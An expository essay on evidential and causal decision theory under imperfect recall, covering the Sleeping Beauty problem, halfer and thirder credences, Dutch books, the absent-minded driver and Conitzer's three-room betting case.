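# Evidential control and self-location: when a choice at one decision point is evidence about another

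## Decision points, self-locating belief and two decision theories

According to evidential decision theory, the rational choice is the act a person would be gladdest to learn she had performed, considering everything the act is evidence for. This is often the act ordinary prudence would recommend. Studying, for example, is good news about an exam because it helps. But an act can also be evidence about things it does not cause, including other choices. A prisoner who stays silent has some reason to think that her twin, in another cell, is staying silent too.

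Choosing is harder when the person is also unsure where she is in the course of events, for example because she may have faced this choice before and forgotten it. She then needs beliefs about her own position as well as a rule for acting on them. Philosophers and computer scientists have found that one way of forming such beliefs works well with evidential reasoning in a wide range of cases. They have also found cases where the combination leads her to follow a plan that she would have rejected at the start. They disagree about whether anything has gone wrong in those cases and, if so, what.

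A decision point is a place in a possible course of events where the agent, or someone who decides as she does, must choose. Her observation at that point is everything she can tell about her situation there. When two points share an observation, she cannot tell them apart, and game theorists put them in one information set. Most formal models assume that agents forget nothing. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption and gives practical reasons for doing so. An engineer may want a program to forget private data, for instance, or may run one program on many machines that have no access to one another's inputs.

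### The Sleeping Beauty problem

A person can know which possible world she lives in without knowing where she is in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he learns from the two books, he may still not know that he is Lingens or which aisle he is standing in, because he lacks a self-locating belief. For a decision maker, self-locating belief is credence about which decision point she is at now, as distinct from credence about which possible world is actual. Philosophers who want a single framework for both kinds of credence use centred worlds, each of which is a possible world together with a designated individual and time.

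Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, showed that the two kinds of uncertainty interact. In the usual version, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands Tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, a drug makes her forget it. Nothing in the room indicates the day, and she knows all this in advance. The question is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed Heads.

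Halfers answer 1/2 because the coin is fair and Beauty knew all along that she would wake, so she learns nothing about the toss by waking. Thirders answer 1/3 because in a thousand runs of the experiment, Beauty would wake about 500 times after Heads and about 1,000 times after Tails, so about a third of her wakings would follow Heads.

Elga defended 1/3 with an argument that does not rely on long-run frequencies. Beauty is in one of three predicaments: Heads and Monday, Tails and Monday, or Tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed Tails, she should think the two Tails predicaments equally likely, because they feel the same to her and the same facts about the world hold in both. Suppose instead she learned that it was Monday. The researchers need the result only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday, so they could toss the coin after the Monday waking. She would then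 be asking about a fair coin that nobody has yet tossed, and her credence in Heads should be 1/2. Heads and Monday is therefore as likely as Tails and Monday. All three predicaments are equally likely, and only one of them includes Heads, so her credence in Heads should be 1/3.

Halfers and thirders each have to accept an awkward consequence. If a halfer splits her Tails credence evenly, she gives 1/2 to Heads and Monday and 1/4 to each of the Tails wakings. If she then learns that it is Monday, ordinary conditioning raises her credence in Heads to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. Some halfers accept this. Double halfers stay at 1/2 after learning the day, so they no longer condition on self-locating information in the ordinary way. If thirders are right, Beauty is certain on Sunday that her credence in Heads will be 1/3 on Monday, although in the meantime she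 will learn nothing that rules out a possible world and her mind will work perfectly. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires her to have that credence already on Sunday. Elga took the case to be a counterexample to the principle.

### Halfing and thirding as general rules

The two answers extend to any arrangement of worlds and decision points. Write P(W) for the agent's credence in world W before she observes anything, and N(W, I) for the number of decision points in W at which she has observation I. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, states the two rules in this form. Under halfing, the agent discards the worlds that do not contain I and keeps the prior odds between the rest:

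$$Cr_{half}(W \mid I) = \frac{P(W)}{\sum_{W':\,N(W',I)\geq 1} P(W')} \quad \text{if } N(W,I)\geq 1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Under thirding she weights each world by how often it contains I:

$$Cr_{third}(W \mid I) = \frac{P(W)\,N(W,I)}{\sum_{W'} P(W')\,N(W',I)}$$

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, N is 1 in the Heads world and 2 in the Tails world. Halfing leaves the odds at one to one. Thirding gives Heads a weight of 1/2 and Tails a weight of 1, so the probability of Heads is 1/3.

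In the game-theoretic literature, the rules are called generalised double halving and generalised thirding (some philosophers call the second the self-indication assumption). Tewolde and colleagues define them using the probability that the agent has the observation at least once and the expected number of times she has it. A double halfer divides the probability of a complete course of events by that probability, while a thirder divides the probability of reaching a particular decision point by that expected number. Beauty is certain to wake at least once, and her expected number of wakings is 3/2. So the halfer's credence in Heads is (1/2)/1 = 1/2, and the thirder's credence in any particular waking is (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3.

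The rules differ only when the present observation occurs more often in some worlds than in others. Once Beauty learns that it is Monday, each world contains her observation exactly once, so the double halfer and the thirder both assign credence 1/2 to heads. Both also assign zero credence to any world that does not contain the observation, whatever was at stake in it.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

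Beliefs alone do not settle what to do. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. If the states S, together with an act A, fix everything the agent cares about, and U measures how much she values the result, then

$$EU_e(A) = \sum_S P(S \mid A)\,U(A \wedge S).$$

The conditional probability P(S | A) carries whatever evidence the act supplies about the state, and it makes no difference whether the act helps to produce the state or merely goes along with it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed what the act does not cause. Causal theorists have written this down in several ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the main ones. In David Lewis's version, each K is a complete hypothesis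 about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now:

$$EU_c(A) = \sum_K P(K)\,U(A \wedge K)$$

Here the probabilities stay the same whichever act she considers.

The standard example that separates the two theories is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already predicted her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the prediction was that she would take that box alone.

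Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case in pounds for an agent who is 95% confident that the prediction is right. The evidential expected value of taking one box is 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and that of taking both is 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. A causal decision theorist starts from her credence p that the million is in the box, because her choice can't affect whether it is there. One box is worth 1,000,000p to her and both boxes are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so she takes both, whatever p is. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always get the million. Two-boxers reply that each of those people would have got £1,000 more by taking both.

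### Policies, ex ante value and Dutch books

Both formulas apply to one act at one moment. An agent can also plan by choosing a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to every observation. "Accept the bet whenever I wake" is a policy for Beauty, but "accept on Monday, refuse on Tuesday" is not, because she cannot tell the days apart.

That restriction gives her a reason to randomise. In one game that Tewolde and colleagues analyse, the player earns 5 only if she goes left at the first point, right at the second, and then chooses correctly at a third, but she cannot tell the first two points apart. She never earns the 5 if she always goes the same way at those two points, but she earns it a quarter of the time if she tosses a fair coin at each and then chooses correctly at the third.

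The ex ante value of a policy is its expected value given the beliefs held before any observation. It is the sum of P(z | policy) × u(z) over every possible outcome z, where u(z) is the payoff. The coin-tosser's policy is worth 5/4. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) put the ex ante value of one-boxing at $750,000 and that of two-boxing at $251,000 when the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right three times in four.

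That calculation conditions on the policy, as an evidential decision theorist would. If the predictor had relied on the agent's genes, a resolution formed in adulthood would come too late to affect the prediction, and a causal decision theorist planning ahead would still plan to take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues explicitly adopt the evidential sense. In Sleeping Beauty the distinction makes no difference, because a plan that Beauty forms on Sunday causes what she does at each waking.

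A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Conitzer describes one that Christopher Hitchcock built for Beauty. On Sunday a bookie sells her, for 15, a bet that pays 30 on Tails. At each waking he sells her, for 10, a bet that pays 20 on Heads. If the coin lands Heads, she spends 25 and gets back 20. If it lands Tails, she spends 35 and gets back 30. A halfer who judges each bet on its own finds them all fair, but she loses 5 either way.

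Such a Dutch book is evidence of irrationality only if the bookie knows no more than the agent does, since anyone can lose to a bookie who has seen how the coin landed. Hitchcock's bookie meets this condition because he could take the same drug and sleep and wake alongside Beauty, and the scheme would still work. Whether Beauty buys the bets depends on her decision theory as well as her credences, and several philosophers have concluded that halfing suits EDT while thirding suits CDT.

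### Candidate locations and controlled points

Each time Beauty wakes, there are two sets of decision points that are easy to confuse. Her candidate locations are the points she gives some credence to occupying now. Her controlled points are those for which her present choice is evidence about what is chosen there, whether or not she might be at them.

An agent has evidential control over a decision point when supposing that she chooses one way rather than another changes her credence about the choice made there. This does not imply causal influence. She can have such control over a past choice, or over one that another person is making out of her reach. Whether she has it, and to what degree, depends on her own beliefs.

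The set of candidate locations and the set of controlled points sometimes coincide. For example, a man standing at his medicine cabinet cannot remember whether he has already been there this evening, so this could be his first visit or his second. Because he is in the same frame of mind and holding the same bottle on each visit, his decision now is good evidence about his decision on the other visit, if there is one. Both visits are therefore candidate locations and controlled points. Sleeping Beauty is in the same position when she wakes with no evidence about which day it is.

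A controlled point need not be a candidate location. A woman who skips the gym because Monday is wet learns something about what she will do if Wednesday is wet, even though she knows it is Monday. Her choice can also be evidence about another person's, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two prisoners serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent; if only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves eight. Suppose the agent is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. Conditional on silence she expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years, and conditional on confessing 0.8 × 5 = 4 years, so an evidential decision theorist stays silent. A causal decision theorist confesses, because confessing shortens her sentence whatever her partner does. The partner's cell is a controlled point but not a candidate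 location, because the agent knows which cell she is in.

The partner's choice plays the same role as the prediction in Newcomb's problem. David Lewis drew this parallel in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. In his version, each prisoner may take a visible thousand dollars, and if one declines, the other receives a million in an opaque box.

An agent may also control only the candidate location she in fact occupies. Someone half asleep hears an alarm and does not know whether it is the first or the second of the morning. At every alarm she tosses a coin to decide whether to get up. Getting up now is no evidence about how the coin lands at the other alarm, so although she has two candidate locations, her act bears only on the one she is at, whichever that is. In an ordinary one-off choice, such as buying a sandwich at a station she will never visit again, a traveller knows where she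 is, and her choice is evidence about no other point.

A small detail can remove a point from one set but not the other. If identical twins are in identical cells and neither can tell which twin she is, each cell is both a candidate location and a controlled point for each of them. If they instead wear shoes of different colours, as in a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma by Cooper and colleagues, and both know who wears which, the twin in red shoes knows she is not the twin in blue. Her sister's cell is then no longer a candidate location for her. But if she believes that shoe colour doesn't affect how either of them decides, her choice is still as good evidence about her sister's as before, so her sister's cell remains a controlled point.

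## Why evidential reasoning works when the agent's situations are indistinguishable

### The evidential reply to Hitchcock's Dutch book

Hitchcock's Dutch book works against a halfer who judges each bet on its own. At each waking, the bookie offers her a ticket that costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed Heads. But whether she would buy it depends on what she learns by buying it.

A Heads ticket gains Beauty 10 if the coin landed Heads and loses her 10 if it landed Tails. But after Tails she wakes twice, in the same state of mind, and hears the same offer both times. Buying now is strong evidence that she also buys on the other day, so an evidential halfer (someone who combines EDT with halfing) expects to lose 20 in the Tails world. She values buying at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 and refusing at 0, so she refuses and is left with only the Sunday ticket, an ordinary fair bet. Briggs (2009), in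 *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, credits this reply to Frank Arntzenius, who compared Beauty's wakings to the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A causal halfer does buy. Whatever her credence that she buys on the other day, that purchase costs her the same whether or not she buys now, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Her expected gain from buying now is ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0. She therefore considers the ticket fair, and a penny off the price is enough to make her buy it.

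The evidential calculation assumes that Beauty is certain she will make the same choice at both wakings. Briggs defends this by pointing out that Beauty's beliefs and desires must be the same on both days, since otherwise she could tell the days apart by examining her own mind. If she also decides by the same procedure each time, she will reach the same decision. If that procedure involves tossing a coin, the probability of each choice is the same on both days, but the coin may land differently.

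The offers have to be indistinguishable too. Joseph Halpern proposed a Dutch book against thirders that consists of two bets. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins her 15 on Heads and loses her 15 on Tails. On Monday, she takes another that loses her 20 on Heads and wins her 10 on Tails, so she loses 5 overall either way. Hitchcock objected that the scheme depends on deceiving her. If she knows that the bookie comes only on Mondays, she can infer from his arrival that it is Monday. Her credence in Heads then becomes ½, and she turns the second bet down. If he comes at every waking, she makes the second bet twice after Tails and ends up 5 ahead.

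### Why two different combinations accept the same bets

Briggs proved that an evidential halfer and a causal thirder agree about every bet of the following kind. The agent can accept or refuse the bet each time she has a certain observation. In world W she has that observation N(W) times, and each acceptance has a net payout of X(W), which may be negative.

A causal thirder counts only the payout from the present bet, because accepting now does not cause her to accept at any other time. She accepts when the sum of Cr_third(W) × X(W) is positive. Thirding makes her credence in each world proportional to P(W)N(W), so her condition is

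$$\sum_W P(W)\,N(W)\,X(W) > 0.$$

An evidential halfer's credence in each world W that contains the observation is proportional to P(W) alone. But she treats accepting now as accepting N(W) times, so her total payoff in W is N(W)X(W). She accepts when the sum of Cr_half(W) × N(W) × X(W) is positive. The causal thirder accepts under the same condition, but she includes the number of bets in her credences instead of the payoffs.

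The sum is also the agent's expected total winnings, judged before the experiment begins. If Beauty chose a policy on Sunday for her wakings, she would use the same test.

An evidential thirder includes the number of bets in both places. She gives a world extra credence because she wakes in it more often, and then multiplies its payoff by the number of wakings as well. Each world therefore gets the weight P(W)N(W)², which counts the wakings twice. A causal halfer leaves them out altogether. In Beauty's case, the four combinations differ in how much she must stand to gain on Heads before she will risk losing 1 at each Tails waking:

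| How Beauty decides | Weight on world W | Gain on Heads she requires |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with halfing | P(W) | 1 |
| CDT with thirding | P(W)N(W) | 2 |
| EDT with halfing | P(W)N(W) | 2 |
| EDT with thirding | P(W)N(W)² | 4 |
| Policy chosen on Sunday | P(W)N(W) | 2 |

If Tails meant ten wakings, the last column would read 1, 10, 10, 100 and 10.

A bookie can exploit the mistakes of both causal halfers and evidential thirders. Hitchcock's scheme offers a gain of 10 on Heads against a loss of 10 per waking on Tails, which only a causal halfer finds fair. Briggs built a matching scheme against evidential thirders. On Sunday Beauty takes a bet that wins her 15 on Heads and loses her 15 on Tails. At each waking the bookie offers her a bet that loses her 20 on Heads and wins her 5 on Tails. An evidential thirder counts the winnings from both Tails wakings, so she values this bet at ⅓ × (−20)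 + ⅔ × 10 = 0 and accepts it for any small extra payment. Apart from that payment, she loses 20 − 15 = 5 on Heads, and on Tails she loses 15 and wins back 10, which is also a loss of 5.

No Dutch book works against an agent who follows the sum above. To prove this, Briggs imagines a second agent who bets only once in each world, at stakes multiplied by the number of times the first agent expects to bet. Whenever the first agent accepts a bet, the second accepts the scaled-up version, so a set of bets that guaranteed the first agent a loss would, when scaled up, guarantee the second agent a loss too. But Paul Teller showed in 1973 that no set of bets can guarantee a loss for someone who bets once per world and updates by ordinary conditioning.

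The proof assumes that accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin and has no effects beyond the stated payout. Briggs also reaches the same pairing of credences and decision theories by asking what credences an agent would adopt to minimize her expected inaccuracy.

### A defence of halfing that depends on EDT

Each rule for credences avoids Dutch books under only one of the two decision theories, so Dutch books cannot settle the dispute between halfers and thirders for someone who has not yet chosen a decision theory. In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) argues that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty's problem, that EDT is a better one, and that Beauty's credence in Heads should therefore be ½.

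One of Zhang's reasons is that people normally apply CDT when the relevant facts are already settled, like the contents of the boxes in Newcomb's problem, whereas on Monday Beauty hasn't yet made her Tuesday decision. This objection is weak because CDT holds fixed whatever the act does not cause, past or future. Because Beauty's memory is erased, buying a ticket on Monday doesn't cause her to buy one on Tuesday.

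Zhang also denies that a causal halfer must lose money. If she is sure that she would buy at the other waking, both buying and refusing are worth about −5 to her, so she could foresee the loss and stay out of the experiment. But she would be staying out because she expects to accept bets that she now wants to avoid, and the Dutch book was meant to expose this conflict.

In Zhang's last argument, Tails leads to 100 wakings. A causal halfer still finds each ticket fair, although buying them all would cost her 1,000 after Tails. An evidential halfer values buying at ½ × 10 − ½ × 1,000 = −495 and refuses. This is a good reason not to combine CDT with halfing, but it doesn't show that CDT is at fault, because a causal thirder also refuses. Her credence in Heads is only 1/101, so she values the ticket at about −9.8. To argue from this case for halfing, Zhang needs a reason to prefer EDT that doesn't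 come from the bets.

Like David Lewis, Zhang holds that Beauty's credence in Heads should rise to ⅔ when she learns that it is Monday. Kai Draper and Joel Pust constructed a Dutch book against people who update in this way, and it works even if they follow EDT. Suppose a bookie sells Beauty a ticket on Sunday for 15 that pays 30 on Tails. On Monday, after telling her the day, he sells her a ticket for 20 that pays 30 on Heads. She faces the Monday offer only once in each world, so EDT and CDT assign buying the ticket the same expected value, ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 20 = 0. She buys both tickets and loses 5 however the coin lands. A double halfer's credence in Heads stays at ½ when she learns the day, so she refuses the Monday ticket. Briggs's result concerns double halfing, and so does the rest of this section.

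### The absent-minded driver

In a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997, the agent's choice affects whether he will face the same choice again, whereas Beauty's actions do not affect how often she wakes. A man plans his drive home along a motorway with two exits. The first leads to a bad part of town (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has passed another.

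Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1. He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability q at each exit, he gets home with probability q(1 − q) and ends up at the motel with probability q², so the ex ante value of his policy is

$$V(q) = 4q(1-q) + q^2 = 4q - 3q^2.$$

This is highest at q = 2/3. He should exit with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

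Now suppose he reconsiders at an exit. He was certain to reach at least one exit, so arriving at one rules out no course of events. If he is an evidential halfer, he therefore keeps the probabilities he had before setting out, and he also treats the q he chooses now as the q he uses at both exits. His expected payoff is again 4q − 3q², so he has no reason to change his plan.

A causal thirder can follow the same policy for a different reason. With q = 2/3, he expects one visit to the first exit and 2/3 of a visit to the second, so he gives credence 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. Exiting now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first exit, his expected payoff at the second is 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, so continuing now is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Since the two acts are worth the same, he is willing to randomise between them.

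If the driver cannot randomise, only an evidential halfer has a stable plan. A causal thirder who intends to continue at every exit thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so he values a single unplanned exit at ½ × 4 = 2, which beats the 1 he expects from continuing. If he instead intends to exit every time, he knows he is at the first exit and would rather continue once and leave at the second. An evidential halfer treats exiting now as evidence that he exits whenever he can, which would mean he is at the first exit and will get 0, so he continues and gets 1.

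An evidential thirder exits too often, though exactly how often depends on what he does with his credence about where he is. Suppose he works it out from the policy he is already following and keeps it fixed while he considers a new q. If a is his credence that he is at the first exit, he maximises

$$a(4q - 3q^2) + (1-a)(4 - 3q),$$

where 4 − 3q is what he can expect if he has already reached the second exit. Thirding sets a = 1/(1 + q), and the only policy he is then happy to keep has q = 4/9. He exits with probability 5/9, and the ex ante value falls to 32/27, or about 1.19.

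Strictly, EDT requires him to condition his credence about his location on the act as well. He then maximises 2(4q − 3q²)/(1 + q) and exits with probability of about 0.47, which gives an ex ante value of about 1.28, still below 4/3. This shortfall comes from dividing by 1 + q, the expected number of exits he visits, which changes with the act he is evaluating. A halfer divides by the probability of coming to an exit, which is 1 whatever he does.

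### The general result

The driver's case depends on a fact that holds for every information set. When an agent first reaches one, she has not yet made any choice there, so what she would do there has no effect on her probability of ever reaching it, although it may well affect how many times she returns.

Tewolde and colleagues turned this into a short proof in their 2023 paper, building on earlier work by Piccione and Rubinstein and by Oesterheld and Conitzer. Let π be the agent's policy and I the information set she is in. Write π′ for the policy that is the same as π everywhere except at I, where she performs the act she is now considering. An evidential halfer values this act at

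$$\frac{1}{P(I)} \sum_{z \text{ through } I} P(z \mid \pi')\,u(z),$$

where the sum runs over the outcomes z that she can reach by way of I. P(I) is the same for every act she might consider, so multiplying by it does not change which act comes out best. Nor does adding the payoffs from all the courses of events that miss I, since she makes no choice at I in any of those. The result of both steps is the sum of P(z | π′) × u(z) over all outcomes, which is the ex ante value of π′.

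An evidential halfer therefore ranks her acts at I exactly as she would have ranked them in advance if she could revise only what her policy prescribes at I. An ex ante optimal policy cannot be improved by such a revision, so she will be willing to follow it wherever she finds herself.

The same conclusion appeared earlier in an online discussion. The post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proved that, for agents who respond only to their present observation, every ex ante optimal policy is consistent with CDT and thirding. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is the view that one should follow such a policy, and SIA is the self-indication assumption.) In a comment, Caspar Oesterheld extended the result to EDT with halfing, noting that this assumes the agent's choice is no evidence about what she does on different observations.

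Another commenter asked what role self-locating credences played in Oesterheld's proof. A halfer divides her credence in each world among the points she might occupy there. An evidential halfer supposes that she acts the same way at all of those points and adds the shares together again, so the division doesn't affect the result. Oesterheld agreed that it was mathematically unnecessary, and said he had included it because people traditionally expect an evidential agent to have self-locating beliefs. So when an evidential halfer observes the same thing at every point she controls, she can decide what to do without any opinion about which point she is at.

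### Policies with several parts

The proof shows that an evidential halfer will not abandon an optimal policy, but she may also keep a poor one. At each information set she takes the rest of her policy as given, and sometimes she can do better only by changing her choices at two information sets at once. Game theorists call a policy an equilibrium if she has no wish to change it at any single information set, as if a different player were in charge of each one.

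Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, give a simple example. A player chooses left or right, forgets what she chose, and then chooses again. Two rights earn her 2, two lefts earn her 1, and a mismatch earns her nothing. If her policy is to go left both times, changing either choice alone would reduce her payoff from 1 to 0, so she keeps to it. This would still be true if two rights earned her a million, so an equilibrium can fall short of the best policy by any amount. With only one information set, every equilibrium for an evidential halfer is optimal, because there is no choice at another information set to hold fixed.

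A causal thirder can get stuck at a suboptimal policy even with one information set. Tewolde and colleagues showed that her valuation of an act, multiplied by the expected number of times she visits the information set, equals the rate at which the ex ante value rises as she makes that act slightly more probable everywhere in the set. In effect, she examines the slope of the ex ante value at her present policy, while an evidential halfer compares the ex ante values of all the policies she could adopt there.

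Causal thirders and evidential halfers disagree in a game where the player earns 5 only if she goes left at one point and right at another that looks the same. Suppose she also has a third option at those two points, after which she earns nothing whatever she does next. Her policy is to take this option, and to make the choice at the last point that earning the 5 requires. A causal thirder sees no benefit in changing, because going left or right just once would not earn her the 5. An evidential halfer sees that tossing a coin at both points would be worth 5/4, and switches. Every ex ante optimal policy is an equilibrium for an evidential halfer, and every equilibrium for an evidential halfer is one for a causal thirder, but neither statement holds in reverse.

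Ex ante optimal policies are the hardest to find. Even deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Equilibria for a causal thirder are easier to find because they only need to satisfy a condition on slopes, so standard methods that improve a policy in small steps will find them. For moderate precision, a computer can do this in time polynomial in the size of the game.

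Equilibria for an evidential halfer fall in between. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues proved that one can also be found in polynomial time at moderate precision if the number of acts at each information set is bounded. Without a bound, this is impossible unless two complexity classes that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. At very high precision, finding either a causal or an evidential equilibrium is hard, and finding an evidential one is probably harder. With several players, an evidential equilibrium may not exist, whereas a causal one always does.

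Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. It may, but causal reasoning takes less computation because it checks less, and the player who takes the worthless third option would pass the check.

Experiments can partly show how much is lost in practice. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight algorithms on 61 decision problems, some with millions of nodes in their decision trees. In one group of problems, a tester runs an AI agent in simulation and deploys it only if it behaves well, and the agent cannot tell the simulation from deployment. In another group, the task is to search for suitable candidates while forgetting the unsuitable ones to protect privacy. The remaining problems are random.

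Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the global optimum, finished in only 28% of the problems. The other seven algorithms search for causal equilibria. Some of them use regret matching, which makes an act more likely the more the agent would have gained by choosing it earlier. One version of regret matching converged in 90% of the problems, compared with 72% for standard gradient descent. The regret-matching methods also matched the best value found by any algorithm in at least 70% of the problems, compared with 44% for gradient descent.

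These equilibria were often optimal. In the paper's main results, Gurobi finished on six problems, and the local methods also found an optimal policy on all six. The local methods did less well on the random problems. On one with about 24,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time but still found a policy worth 0.72, while the local methods typically stopped at 0.68 or lower. On another, Gurobi reached 1.00 and the local methods reached at most 0.95.

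## How it fails when a correlated decision point is ruled out as the present one

An evidential halfer follows the best plan as long as her choice is evidence only about decision points where she observes the same thing. Conitzer devised a case in which her choice is also evidence about decision points where she observes something else, and in that case she accepts bets that together guarantee a loss. Switching to thirding does not help her, because both rules give her the same credences in this case.

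### Three rooms and two coins

Researchers wake Beauty on Monday and again on Tuesday, and by Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. Each time she wakes in a white, black or grey room, and the colour is her only clue to her situation. Two fair coins determine the colours. The first has a white side and a black side and decides Monday's room. The second has a grey side and a side marked "opposite" and decides Tuesday's room. If the second coin lands Grey, Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands Opposite, Tuesday's room is black when Monday's was white, and white when Monday's was black.

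The coins can land in four ways, each with probability 1/4. Each world's name gives the two results in order, so WO is the world where the first coin lands White and the second lands Opposite.

| | WG | WO | BO | BG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday | grey | black | white | grey |

Suppose Beauty wakes and sees white walls. She rules out BG, which has no white room. Each of the other three worlds has exactly one, so she gives each a credence of 1/3 under both halfing and thirding. It is Monday if she is in WG or WO, and Tuesday if she is in BO. If she sees black walls instead, she rules out WG and gives 1/3 to each of WO, BO and BG.

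These credences are undisputed because of the grey room. Michael Titelbaum's earlier puzzle, Technicolor Beauty, has almost the same structure but no grey room. It adds a piece of coloured paper to the ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem, red on one day and blue on the other, and a separate random device decides which colour comes first. Sleeping through Tuesday corresponds to waking in the grey room. When Beauty sees red paper, the standard halfing rule lowers her credence in Heads from 1/2 to 1/3. The philosopher John Pittard objected that an irrelevant colour should not have this effect.

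A halfer can avoid it by reasoning as if someone had picked her present waking at random from all her wakings in the actual world. She is then certain to see red in the Heads world that starts with red, but has only an even chance of seeing it in each of the two Tails worlds. Her credence in Heads is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2. In the three-room case, the revised rule still gives credences of 1/3 each, because Beauty wakes twice in every world and so has an even chance of seeing white in each of WG, WO and BO. She could get a different answer by leaving the grey wakings out of the draw, but Conitzer finds it hard to justify doing so without appealing to the bets.

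### Two bets and a sure loss

On Sunday, a bookie offers Beauty bet 1, which costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands Grey. Whenever she wakes in the white or the black room, he offers her bet 2, which costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin lands Opposite. He offers nothing in the grey room. She therefore gets one chance to take bet 2 if the coin lands Grey and two chances if it lands Opposite. If she accepts every offer, her net payoffs are:

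| | WG | WO | BO | BG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, bet 1 | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday, bet 2 | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday, bet 2 | no offer | +9 | +9 | no offer |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Beauty loses 2 in every world. The bookie needs no inside knowledge, because he only has to see the colour of the room, which Beauty can see too. Like Hitchcock's bookie, he could sleep and wake alongside her with the same memory loss, and he could tell her his whole scheme in advance.

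Bet 1 is a good bet. It wins 22 or loses 20 with equal probability, so it is worth +1 on average, and both evidential and causal decision theorists buy it. A policy of always accepting bet 2 is a bad one. It wins 18 in total if the coin lands Opposite and loses 24 if it lands Grey, so its ex ante value is

$$\tfrac12 \times 18 - \tfrac12 \times 24 = -3.$$

If Beauty could settle everything on Sunday, she would buy bet 1 and refuse bet 2 every time.

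But suppose she is now in the white room and has to decide about bet 2. The offer in the black room is the same in every respect except the colour of the walls, so she takes her choice here as a reliable sign of her choice there. If she follows EDT, she reasons that the coin has landed Opposite with probability 2/3, in which case accepting now means accepting on both days and winning 18. With probability 1/3 it has landed Grey, and accepting loses her 24. The value of accepting is

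$$\tfrac23 \times 18 - \tfrac13 \times 24 = +4,$$

while refusing is worth 0. She accepts. She would reason in the same way in the black room, so she accepts every bet the bookie offers and loses 2.

A causal decision theorist in the white room leaves out the bet in the black room, because her present choice has no effect on it. For her, the gain from accepting is

$$\tfrac23 \times 9 - \tfrac13 \times 24 = -2.$$

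She refuses bet 2 in both rooms and keeps bet 1.

Foresight alone does not protect the evidential decision theorist from a sure loss. On Sunday she would reject bet 2 if she could, but if she knows that she will accept it later and has no way to bind herself to refuse it, she still has good reason to buy bet 1. Without bet 1, she faces an even chance of winning 18 or losing 24. Bet 1 pays out exactly when bet 2 loses, so buying it replaces an average loss of 3 with a certain loss of 2.

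### The world she leaves out

Three worlds contain a black room, and accepting bet 2 there wins 9 in WO and BO but loses 24 in BG. When Beauty accepts in the white room, she learns that her policy is to accept in the black room too, and that policy would apply in all three worlds. But she already knows from the white walls that she is not in BG. Her calculation therefore includes the wins in WO and BO but leaves out the loss in BG. Conitzer describes this as a selection bias.

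The omitted world accounts exactly for the difference between her valuation and the ex ante value. There is a white room with probability 3/4, and given that there is one, always accepting is worth +4. With probability 1/4 the world is BG, and always accepting loses 24:

$$-3 = \tfrac34 \times (+4) + \tfrac14 \times (-24).$$

From the black room she correspondingly leaves out WG. Each Grey world therefore enters her calculations in only one room, while each Opposite world enters in both. Weighted by the prior probabilities, accepting contributes ¼ × (18 + 18 − 24) = +3 from each room, for a total of +6. This exceeds the true value of −3 by 9 because she has counted the Opposite worlds' average contribution to the policy (½ × 18) twice. For a causal decision theorist, each room contributes ¼ × (9 + 9 − 24) = −1.5, and the sum is the correct −3.

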